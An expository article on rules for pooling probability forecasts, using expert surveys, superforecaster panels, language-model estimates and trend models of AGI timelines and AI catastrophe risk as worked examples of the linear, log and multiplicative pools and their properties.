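# Choosing a pooling rule to combine expert and model forecasts about advanced AI

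## Forecasts about advanced AI and the problem of combining them

AI researchers, professional forecasters and, more recently, AI systems have published probabilities for events such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most kinds of mental work) or a catastrophe caused by AI. These estimates often differ widely, but a civil servant or grant-maker who has to plan around them usually needs a single number. A pooling rule is a function that produces one from several probabilities for the same event. Two published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, 20% and 0.12%, pool to about 10% under one common rule and about 2% under another.

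The rules do not always give such different results. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025), a philosophical survey, describes three hypothetical epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The same two rules combine these forecasts into 50% and 49%. The choice matters most when some of the probabilities are very small or very large, as they often are in forecasts of AI risk.

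### Where the numbers come from

Many of the most quoted figures come from surveys of AI researchers. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). For questions about dates, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2047 date therefore already comes from a pooling rule, the linear pool, which takes an arithmetic average of probabilities. Combining it with another forecast adds a second round of pooling.

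Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50% date was 2116. Respondents who named a year for a fixed probability put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a fixed year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues did not know which format is more accurate and gave the two equal weight. No pooling rule can correct such differences, because they are already in the forecasts being pooled.

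A survey figure therefore records what people close to the technology believe in response to one wording of the question. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these people are not practised forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, adds that experts necessarily lack a track record on AGI, so it is hard to tell how far to trust their percentages.

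Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy on short-run questions, mostly geopolitical ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, surveys them every month alongside AI experts and the general public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the design of this panel, known as LEAP. When a superforecaster gives a probability of 5%, other people have checked that person's past 5% forecasts. But those forecasts concerned elections and wars over months, and it is uncertain how well the skill carries over to a new technology over decades. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress by more than the experts did.

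Language models now supply forecasts too, and it matters how one obtains them, the simplest way being to ask. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models without web access a question from the 2023 survey about the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

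The models' close agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the training data, including published expert polls, and developers' choices in aligning the models. Pooling the researchers' survey with the models' answers may therefore count the survey twice.

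The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a purpose-built forecasting system from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and a further model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability, so this number is also a pool. The best such systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters on ordinary short-run questions. It is less clear how they do on questions of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?" According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the models of a year earlier did significantly worse on these.

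Quantitative trend models extend a measured series into the future. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios and timelines, described a simple model of when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so capable that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's input is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, and it assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would take about 15 months.

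The group's fuller model runs three versions of the exercise, based on uplift, company revenue and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. It then mixes the resulting distributions with weights that each forecaster chooses. Its output assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The output also leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, which the forecasters add by hand. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

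That caution has some support. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based distribution had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

### Events and dates

Some of these forecasts give one probability for a yes/no event, such as a catastrophe before 2100. Others give a probability distribution over the years in which something might arrive. The probability that it arrives before any given deadline is the share of the distribution that falls before that date. However, a single probability for 2100 does not show whether the danger falls in the 2030s or the 2090s.

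A distribution over dates must also include the probability that the event never happens, which published figures often report separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives 80% to AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, 25% to arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall probability by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, too low to report that experts expect AGI by then, and it passes 50% only some years later. This calculation is approximate because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same person. The institute asked whether more than half of the LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, so the 80% is a forecast of the panelists' future judgment.

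Before pooling forecasts, one has to check that they concern the same event, with the same deadline and under the same conditions. If a trend model's date assumes no slowdown and a panel's date allows for one, the two dates answer different questions.

### Odds, log-odds and scores

Several pooling rules work with odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

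| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | −6.91 |

Probabilities of 0.1% and 1% differ by less than one percentage point, but they are 2.3 units apart in log-odds, further than 20% is from 50%. Rules that average log-odds are therefore much more sensitive to differences between very small probabilities than rules that average the probabilities themselves.

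Odds also make it simple to update on evidence. Suppose a forecaster at 20% sees evidence that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. The odds triple from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%, and the log-odds rise by ln 3, or 1.10. But log-odds are minus infinity at 0% and plus infinity at 100%, and the researchers' answers on extinction ranged from 0% to 100%.

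Comparing pooling rules by their results requires a measure of accuracy. The simplest is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, of a hundred events they give a 20% chance, about twenty happen. Calibration is not enough by itself, because someone who knows that a fifth of all the questions will come out "yes" can answer 20% to every one and be perfectly calibrated without knowing which questions are more likely to come out "yes".

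Scoring rules penalize both faults. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Both are averaged over many questions, and lower is better. Alexander recounts that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, within the year, and AI solved one. That forecast gets a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90 and a log loss of −ln 0.05 = 3.0. A forecast of 0.5% would have gotten 0.99 and 5.3. The two Brier scores are close because the Brier score cannot exceed 1, whereas log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. A pooling rule can therefore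 do well on one score and badly on the other.

Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes p and reports q, the score they expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q = p. A forecaster who believes 30% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 30% and 0.25 from reporting either 10% or 50%. Not every plausible measure favors honest reports. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting 30% and 0.30 from reporting 0%, and so would do best to claim certainty that the event won't happen.

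All of this depends on learning the outcome. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, and a correct forecast of human extinction could never be scored. The evidence about which pooling rules are accurate therefore comes from questions that have already resolved, nearly all of them short-term.

### What a pool is for

People want more than accuracy from a pool. Elkin and Pettigrew list several purposes, including presenting a group's views to a policymaker, revising one's own opinion after learning of a disagreement, and deciding on behalf of a group. They hold that no one strategy works for every occasion. For forecasts about AI, it helps to separate the aims of summarizing opinion, estimating the truth, and guiding a decision.

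In the survey of researchers, the median estimate was 5%, but a minority with high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. Either figure represents the respondents fairly if it is reported with the range of the middle 90% of answers, which was 0% to 70%.

An estimate of the truth, unlike a summary of opinions, can correctly be a number that nobody in the group holds. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, each sees a different and independent piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 7/3. Someone who had both would multiply by 7/3 twice, reach odds of 5.4 and believe 84%. That figure would be wrong as a summary of the two forecasters' opinions, but it is the right conclusion from their combined evidence. If they had both read the same evidence, the right conclusion would have been 70%. We can't tell from the forecasts alone which case applies,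 so estimating the truth requires some judgment about how much the forecasters' information overlaps, while summarizing their opinions does not.

Suppose a safeguard costs 5 units and would prevent a loss of 100 if the catastrophe were otherwise to happen. It is worth buying when the probability is above 5%. The researchers' median is exactly 5%, and their mean is well above it. The median would stay at 5% even if everyone in the upper half doubled their estimate. This stability keeps a few wild answers from distorting a summary, but it can be a serious defect when deciding whether to act, because the possibility that the worried minority is right may be the main reason to act. Elkin and Pettigrew suggest that when a board or committee pools in order to act as one body, its members also bear some collective responsibility for how they pool.

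Some decisions require more than one pooled number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and a 5% chance if it progresses rapidly. A government considering whether to slow AI down needs both figures, because merging them would hide the difference in risk. That difference is only a rough guide to what a slowdown would achieve, since a world where AI progresses slowly without intervention, perhaps because the technology is harder to build, may differ in other ways from one where a government slows it down.

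## The main pooling rules and when each gives the right answer

Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% probability that AI will do most AI research by 2030, and another gives 80%. The linear pool is 55%, the log pool 57% and the multiplicative pool 63%. Any of these can be the correct probability, depending on how the forecasters reached their numbers.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, matched pooling rules to situations. For each situation, they specified how the outcome and two reports are generated, derived the probability of the outcome given the reports, and checked the derivation with at least 100,000 simulated rounds. Most of their analysis covers only two reports on a yes/no question. Larger groups need further assumptions about how the reports depend on one another.

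### The formulas

The linear pool is the weighted average of the reports:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. With equal weights, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8 give 0.55, and with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, they give 0.60.

The log pool converts each forecast to log-odds, takes the weighted average L, and converts back to a probability with P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ). For example, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8 have log-odds of −0.847 and 1.386. With equal weights, the average is 0.270, which corresponds to a probability of 0.57. Working in odds gives the same result, since the square root of 3/7 × 4 is 1.31, and 1.31/(1 + 1.31) is 0.57. Weights of 0.4 on the first forecast and 0.6 on the second give 0.62.

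*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), an article on pooling language models' forecasts, points out that both rules transform each forecast, average the results and then reverse the transformation. In the linear pool, the transformation leaves each forecast unchanged.

With more than two outcomes, the log pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to sum to one. In an example from Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one expert gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, which is 15:9:1 as odds, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%, or 15:1:4. The geometric means of these odds are 15:3:2, so the log pool gives 75%, 15% and 10%. The linear pool would give 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%.

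The multiplicative pool multiplies the odds and takes no root. For 0.3 and 0.8 the combined odds are 12/7, or 1.71, and the probability is 0.63. In terms of probabilities, the formula for two reports is

P = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

This rule adds the forecasters' log-odds, while the log pool averages them, so the result can lie outside the range of the reports. For example, two reports of 80% give 94%. A weighted version multiplies each forecaster's log-odds by a weight before adding, and the weights need not sum to one. Elkin and Pettigrew treat the log pool as the special case in which the weights sum to one.

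If one forecaster reports exactly 0%, the log pool and the multiplicative pool both give 0%, however high the other forecasts are, unless one of them is 100%. In that case, neither rule gives an answer.

### Rival models and the linear pool

Imagine two models of AI progress. One assumes that AI will keep speeding up its own development, and gives an 80% chance that AI does most AI research by 2030. The other assumes that shortages of chips and electricity will hold development back, and gives 30%. If exactly one model applies and we do not know which, the probability of the event is

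P(event) = P(model 1) × P(event given model 1) + P(model 2) × P(event given model 2).

The linear pool averages the models' forecasts, weighting each by the probability that its model applies. If two models forecast 80% and 30% and are equally likely to apply, the answer is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%. The simulated case in Tammet and colleagues has the same structure, because a question mentions "Cambridge" and it is unclear whether the person asking means the English or the American city.

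In this derivation, each weight is the probability that the corresponding model applies, so the weights should change as evidence comes in. If last year's data had a probability of 60% under the first model and 20% under the second, equal weights become 75% and 25%. The AI Futures Project pools this way when it mixes distributions from several versions of its timelines model.

The derivation supports averaging the two models' outputs only if exactly one of the models applies, which is a strict condition. If AI speeds up its own development until chips run short, for example, neither model describes what happens.

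The right rule also depends on whether the probabilities come from rival models of the same event or refer to separate events. Suppose one company has a 30% chance of automating its research by 2030 and another has an 80% chance. If the two outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one company succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 86%. It is 80% if the second company succeeds whenever the first does, and it could be as high as 100% if they tend to succeed in different circumstances. Averaging would give 55%, which is too low because the second company alone has an 80% chance.

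### Separate evidence and the multiplicative pool

Now suppose two experts both start at 50% and then learn different things. One sees unpublished test results at an AI company. The other interviews researchers elsewhere about how much work they hand over to AI. The first expert then reports 30% and the second reports 80%.

A prior probability of 50% means odds of 1, so each expert's reported odds equal their likelihood ratio, the factor by which their evidence multiplied the odds. The ratios are 3/7 for one expert and 4 for the other. If the evidence is also independent given the outcome, the ratios multiply to 12/7, and the right answer is the multiplicative pool, 63%. Independence given the outcome means that someone who knew whether the event would happen could learn nothing more about the interviews from the test results.

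Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a medical case that shows why the pooled probability should sometimes be higher than every individual forecast. A doctor is 97% confident about a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence, although a second favorable opinion seems like a reason to raise it. If the doctors had independent evidence and a prior of 50%, multiplicative pooling would give 99.9%.

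A prior other than 50% requires a correction. Each reported odds figure already contains the prior odds, so the product of n reports contains them n times when it should contain them once. For a shared prior probability π, the formula becomes

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ × ((1 − π)/π)ⁿ⁻¹.

Tammet and colleagues derive this for two reports, and Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, derive an equivalent formula for any number. The correction can reverse the conclusion. Alex Mennen's essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who both report 25% after seeing independent evidence. If they started at 50%, both found evidence against the event and the combined answer is 10%, but if they started at 10%, both found evidence for it and the combined answer is 50%.

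If two experts report 30% and 80%, a prior of 10% gives a combined forecast of 94%. A prior of 80% gives 30%, because the expert who still says 80% has learned nothing that favors either outcome, and only the other expert's evidence changes the forecast.

In this formula, the prior includes everything the forecasters know in common. Two AI experts who have read the same papers and surveys should therefore set π to the probability that this shared material supports, and count only their private evidence separately. If they would draw different conclusions from the shared material, Dietrich and List suggest taking the log pool of their priors and then applying each person's private evidence. For instance, if private evidence moved one expert from 10% to 30% and the other from 50% to 80%, the pooled prior odds are 1/3, the likelihood ratios are 27/7 and 4, and the pooled probability is 84%.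 Dietrich and List acknowledge that this method is demanding because it requires knowing each person's prior.

### Repeated or exaggerated evidence and the log pool

If two experts start at 50%, read the same reports on AI progress and each arrive at 30%, the combined forecast should be 30%. The log pool gives 30%, while the multiplicative pool counts the evidence twice and gives 16%.

When everyone agrees on 30%, the log pool, the linear pool and the median all give 30%, so this case does not favor the log pool. The rules differ only when the experts disagree, and experts with the same prior and the same evidence should agree if they reason correctly. If they have the same evidence but started from different priors, the log pool of their reports equals the log pool of their priors, updated once on that evidence. This property, called external Bayesianity, is the main theoretical argument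 for the log pool, though it does not show that the pooled prior was a good one.

Tammet and colleagues also find that the log pool is exact for two overconfident forecasters who have independent evidence, start at 50% and each report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. For example, a forecaster whose evidence supports odds of 4 to 1 reports 16 to 1. Averaging the two doubled log-odds gives the sum of the justified ones, which is what the multiplicative pool would give if neither forecaster exaggerated. If they report 30% and 80%, their evidence justifies 40% and 67%. The multiplicative pool of those probabilities is 57%, the same as the log pool of the reports.

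This justification becomes less plausible with more than two forecasters. The log pool divides the sum of the log-odds by the number of forecasters, so with ten forecasters, each would have to exaggerate the log-odds tenfold for the result to be exact.

The log pool is also useful when forecasters report whole distributions. For example, two testers might measure how often an AI system fails at a certain kind of task, with one finding 12 failures in 20 attempts and the other 18 in 20. If both begin by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the log pool of their distributions is the distribution that 15 failures in 20 would give. Multiplying their distributions gives the result for 30 failures in 40, which is correct if the two tests used different tasks but overcounts the evidence if the tasks overlapped. When the overlap is unknown, the log pool avoids double counting, but it ignores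 some evidence if the tests were separate.

Many pairs of AI experts have read the same papers, but each also knows something private, so their evidence is neither fully shared nor independent. Tammet and colleagues simulated a case in which each report drew on one shared and one private observation. They multiplied both forecasters' log-odds by the same factor and added the results. A factor of 0.5 gives the log pool and a factor of 1 gives the multiplicative pool. The best factor was 0.6, but even that lost some accuracy, because the right adjustment depends on the shared observation, which varied between rounds. If we know what probability the shared evidence alone supports, we can use it as π in the corrected formula above.

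### Medians and trimmed means

The median is the middle report when we sort them. With an even number of reports, it is the average of the middle two, so for 0.3 and 0.8 it is 0.55. A weighted median is the report at which the running total of the weights reaches one half. With an odd number of reports, the median is the same whether we use probabilities or log-odds.

A trimmed mean drops an equal number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. A winsorized mean replaces those extreme reports with the nearest remaining value. With only two reports there is nothing to trim, so both means equal the linear pool.

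The median and the trimmed mean help when most reports are sound and a few are mistakes. Suppose five people give 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 90%, and the last has misread the question and given the probability that the event will not happen. The linear pool is 21% and the log pool is 9%. The median is 4%, and so is the mean after trimming one report from each end.

The same rules do badly if the outlier is the only person who knows something. The discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds* includes two examples in which nine people give a probability of one in 100 million and a tenth gives one in ten. In the first, the question is whether a lottery ticket will win, and the tenth person is wrong. In the second, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. The nine calculate how rarely such a sequence would occur by chance, while the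 tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Since the forecasts are identical in both examples, we need to know the context to decide whether to discard the outlier.

The historical evidence is mixed too. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, cites one comparison that found no significant difference between the mean and the median, one in which the mean did better, and two in which the median did better. These studies mostly concern forecasts of quantities, so they are only indirect evidence about how to pool probabilities.

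### What the wrong rule costs

For two reports, the linear, log and multiplicative pools fall on the same side of 50%. The linear pool exceeds 50% when p₁ + p₂ > 1. The multiplicative pool exceeds 50% when p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which simplifies to the same condition. The log pool's condition takes the square root of both sides of that inequality, which doesn't change when it holds. A test that only counts how often a rule lands on the correct side of 50% therefore cannot distinguish these rules.

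The result does not extend to three reports. For 75%, 75% and 5%, the linear pool is 52%, the log pool 44% and the multiplicative pool 32%. The result is also of little help when the threshold for acting is far from 50%. If two forecasters put the chance of a serious accident at 12% and 1%, the linear pool is 6.5%, the log pool 3.6% and the multiplicative pool 0.14%. If a safeguard is worth buying when the chance of an accident is above 5%, it is worth buying only under the linear pool.

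Tammet and colleagues measured the effect of a mismatch as the extra log loss, in bits (base-2 logarithms), compared with reporting the true probability. In betting terms, someone who divides their money between the two outcomes in proportion to the pooled probability, at even odds, ends up with half as much for each bit lost as they would have by using the true probability. The three rules had the following losses, in bits per forecast.

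| Situation | Linear pool | Log pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two alternatives applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, prior of 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

A loss of 0.089 bits per bet accumulates. After ten bets, someone who averaged probabilities in the second situation would expect to have about 54% of the wealth of someone who multiplied odds, and after a hundred bets about 1/478. The multiplicative pool lost 0.056 bits per forecast when it was not corrected for a prior of 30%.

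They also simulated deciding whether to send a possibly faulty AI answer for human review. With independent evidence and a review costing 20% of the loss it could prevent, averaging raised the avoidable expense from 16.5% to 18.2% of that loss. When a review cost half the loss, all three rules led to the same decisions and expense.

In the table, the log pool has the smallest worst-case loss, 0.070 bits. This favors using it when we can't tell which situation applies, but the figures depend on the reports the simulations generated. The log pool's loss in the first row is only 0.002 bits, but it can be much larger when the reports are far apart. If two equally likely models give 50% and 1%, the correct probability is 25.5%, the log pool gives 9%, and the expected loss is 0.16 bits, about eighty times the figure in the table.

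### The debate over a default rule

People often have to choose a rule without knowing how much evidence the forecasters share or whether they rely on rival models. In 2021 the log pool gained support as a default among people who work with forecasts. The main empirical evidence for it was *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which pooled forecasts on geopolitical questions from more than 1,300 people. The log pool had better Brier scores than the linear pool or the median, and extremizing its result improved the scores further.

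Supporters also valued the log pool's sensitivity to differences between very small probabilities. Suppose an outsider gives 10% and an insider with special knowledge gives 0.1%. If the insider instead gives 0.01%, the linear pool stays at about 5%, while the log pool falls from 1.0% to 0.3%. If the insider has good reasons for the lower figure, the linear pool loses most of that information.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* disputes this argument because an extreme probability need not reflect strong evidence. For example, someone with no special knowledge of the next 20 tosses of a coin gives each possible sequence a probability of about one in a million. Someone who gives one sequence 10% is making a more surprising claim and presumably has a reason for it, even though 10% is less extreme. A single careless forecaster can also pull the log pool as close to zero as they like by reporting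 a small enough probability, whereas one of a hundred forecasters can move the linear pool by at most one percentage point.

Mennen's main objection concerns experts with rival models. If one expert is right and we don't know which, the correct probability is the average of theirs, for the reason given above. Expected losses should be averaged too. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and two equally credible models give it probabilities of 10% and 0.1%. The expected loss is 10 under one model and 0.1 under the other, which average to 5.05. With the log pool of about 1%, the expected loss would be only about 1, and someone relying on it would spend too little on prevention.

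A reader replied to Mennen with a simulation that favors the log pool. In it, several experts observe the same unfolding process, each at a random moment, and nobody knows who looked last. The best forecast would be the latest observer's, because that expert has seen everything the others saw. Later observers tend to give more extreme probabilities, so averaging log-odds, which gives extreme forecasts more influence, beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings. The setup resembles a panel of AI experts in which some follow the latest results and others have not updated for a year, although it assumes that the extreme forecasters are extreme because they know more.

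*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) compared ways of averaging repeated forecasts by an AI system and found that log-odds averaging (the log pool) did not consistently beat ordinary averaging (the linear pool). The log pool was, however, less affected by runs that failed and returned 50% by default. If four runs give 95% and one fails, the linear pool drops by 9 percentage points and the log pool by only 4. This is a good reason to prefer the log pool for such a system, but discarding the failed run would work better than either.

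The choice can also depend on which errors matter most. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden look for the pooled forecast that guarantees the largest improvement over picking one expert at random, whatever the outcome. This is the linear pool under the Brier score and the log pool under log loss. For example, if two experts report 10% and 50%, the linear pool is 30%, which improves the expected Brier score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. The log pool is 25%, which improves the expected log loss by 0.11 in both cases. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the experts' evidence, but it is modest because it covers only the improvement over a random choice between them.

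Supporters of the log pool soon accepted that the linear pool was better for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions, but they kept the log pool as the default for forecasts from people who had already weighed all the considerations they knew of. It is hard to tell which kind of forecast an AI expert is giving. An expert who expects rapid progress may still have allowed for a chip shortage, so an answer of 80% may reflect more than one model. A survey could ask each expert for the probability of the event under each model and the probability that each model is right. The linear pool would then be the correct way to combine the models, and the choice between the log pool and the multiplicative pool would arise only when experts disagree about the same model.

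## Properties a pooling rule should have

When we don't know how forecasters reached their numbers, we can't derive the right pooling rule from their situation, but we can list the properties a good rule should have and check which rules have them. Dietrich and List favor this approach because it lets us judge one property at a time instead of a whole formula. Tammet and colleagues point out that such properties don't show which rule is correct for a particular set of reports. The tests below expose some serious defects, but sometimes the rule that fails a test gives the better answer. The tests use equal weights unless stated otherwise.

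### Coherence

A pool is coherent if its probabilities sum to one over a set of outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility. Suppose a survey asks whether AGI will arrive before 2035, from 2035 to 2049, or later (including never). Three forecasters answer (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The median for each period is 0.2, so the three medians sum to only 0.6. The linear, log and multiplicative pools all give one third to each period.

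Acting on incoherent probabilities can guarantee a loss. A group that took the medians as fair prices would sell three bets for 20 cents each, with each bet paying a dollar if AGI arrives in its period. The group would collect 60 cents and pay out a dollar whatever happened. Dividing each median by 0.6 makes them sum to one, but the result for each period then depends on people's forecasts for the others. Yes/no questions don't have this problem, because the median probabilities of yes and no always sum to one.

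The log pool is coherent only if we pool all the periods together. If we treat each period as a separate yes/no question and average the log-odds, each period gets 31%, and the total is 94% instead of 100%. This mistake is easy to make when a forecasting site lists the periods as separate questions.

### Marginalization and event-wise independence

A rule has the marginalization property if merging outcomes before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. Suppose two forecasters assign probabilities of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to the same three periods. The linear pool gives the last period 20%, as both forecasters do, whether or not we first merge the two earlier periods into "before 2050".

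The log pool's probability for the last period depends on whether we merge the first two periods before pooling. With three periods, the geometric means are 0.346, 0.346 and 0.2, which sum to 0.893, so rescaling raises the last to 22.4%. If we merge the first two periods, both forecasters say 80% and 20%, and the log pool gives the last period 20%. The multiplicative pool gives it 14.3% with three periods and 5.9% with two.

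The gap grows with disagreement about the earlier periods. If the forecasters answer (0.78, 0.02, 0.2) and (0.02, 0.78, 0.2), the log pool gives the last period 44%, though both forecasters gave it 20%. The geometric mean of two unequal numbers is lower than their ordinary average, so the log pool shifts probability from outcomes on which people disagree to outcomes on which they agree. A survey designer could raise the pooled probability of a late arrival from 20% to 44% just by splitting the years before 2050 into two periods.

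Event-wise independence requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the reports for that event. For rules that always return coherent probabilities, this property is equivalent to marginalization. The median has event-wise independence, but it is not coherent and fails marginalization. In the example with three forecasters, the medians for the first two periods are 0.2 each, but the median for the merged period is 0.8.

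Dietrich and List give two practical reasons to want event-wise independence. A panel can split a large problem into questions and pool each one without looking at the rest, and nobody can change the answer to one question by adding or removing others. However, the property leaves little room to trust different people on different outcomes. Suppose we give the first forecaster three quarters of the weight for the period before 2035, and the second three quarters for 2035 to 2049. If they report (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the weighted averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which sum to 1.2 instead of 1.

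Dietrich and List also doubt that event-wise independence is desirable when the aim is to estimate the truth, because reports about other outcomes can contain relevant information. For example, suppose the forecasters who answered (0.78, 0.02, 0.2) and (0.02, 0.78, 0.2) both began by treating the three periods as equally likely. One then saw strong evidence against 2035 to 2049, and the other saw independent evidence against the years before 2035. Together they have evidence against both early periods, and the correct probability for the last period is the multiplicative pool, 56%. If we knew only that each gave 20% to the last period, the same reasoning would give 11%. A rule that ignores how forecasters divide probability among the earlier years can therefore discard the most useful part of their forecasts.

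### Unanimity and the range of the reports

If all forecasters give the same probabilities for every outcome, it seems natural that the pool should give those probabilities too. The linear pool, the log pool and the median do this, but the multiplicative pool turns three forecasts of 70% into 93%.

Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, argues that unanimity is a reasonable requirement only when people share the same information. When people reach the same figure from independent private evidence, the right conclusion depends on their shared prior, and it equals that figure only if that figure was also their prior. Unanimity is therefore a much more plausible requirement for an AI panel whose members have discussed the question and exchanged sources than for experts who work at different companies and can't share what they know.

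A stricter version of unanimity applies to single events. If all forecasters give an event the same probability, the pool should too, even if they disagree about other events. The log pool fails this version, since it returned 22.4% for a period to which both forecasters gave 20%.

Elkin and Pettigrew discuss boundedness, a related property that requires the pooled probability to lie between the lowest and highest reports. This is desirable partly because a group's estimates often fall on both sides of the truth. The linear pool and the median are always bounded. The log pool is bounded on yes/no questions but not when there are more outcomes, and the multiplicative pool can give a probability outside that range in either case.

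They also consider whether each member would be content with bets made at the group's price. If two people give an event 20% and 80%, and the group pays 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar, the first person expects the group to lose 30 cents. Any rule that returns a single number will disappoint someone in this way when people disagree, so this requirement doesn't help us choose between the four rules.

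### Shared and private evidence

Suppose two forecasters put the chance that AI will do most AI research by 2030 at 20% and 80%. A company then publishes a test result that is four times as likely if this will happen as if it won't. External Bayesianity requires the pooling rule to give the same answer whether we pool the original forecasts and then update the pooled forecast, or update each forecast and then pool them.

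If we pool first, the linear pool is 50%, and the test result raises it to 80%. If the forecasters update first, they move to 50% and 94%, which average to 72%. The log pool gives 80% both ways. The multiplicative pool gives 80% if we pool first and 94% if we update first, because it then counts the same test result twice. With two forecasters, the median is the same as the linear pool. With an odd number, the median gives the same answer in either order on yes/no questions, because the shared test result doesn't change who is in the middle.

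The general calculation shows why the log pool passes. If the forecasters have odds o₁ to oₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, shared evidence with a likelihood ratio of ℓ turns each forecaster's odds into ℓoᵢ. The pool of the updated odds is

(ℓo₁)^w₁ × … × (ℓoₙ)^wₙ = ℓ^(w₁ + … + wₙ) × (o₁^w₁ × … × oₙ^wₙ).

The last factor is the pool of the original odds. If the weights sum to one, there is a single factor of ℓ and the evidence counts once, but in the multiplicative pool every weight is one, so the evidence counts n times. The same algebra works for more than two outcomes, with the probability of the evidence under each outcome in place of ℓ.

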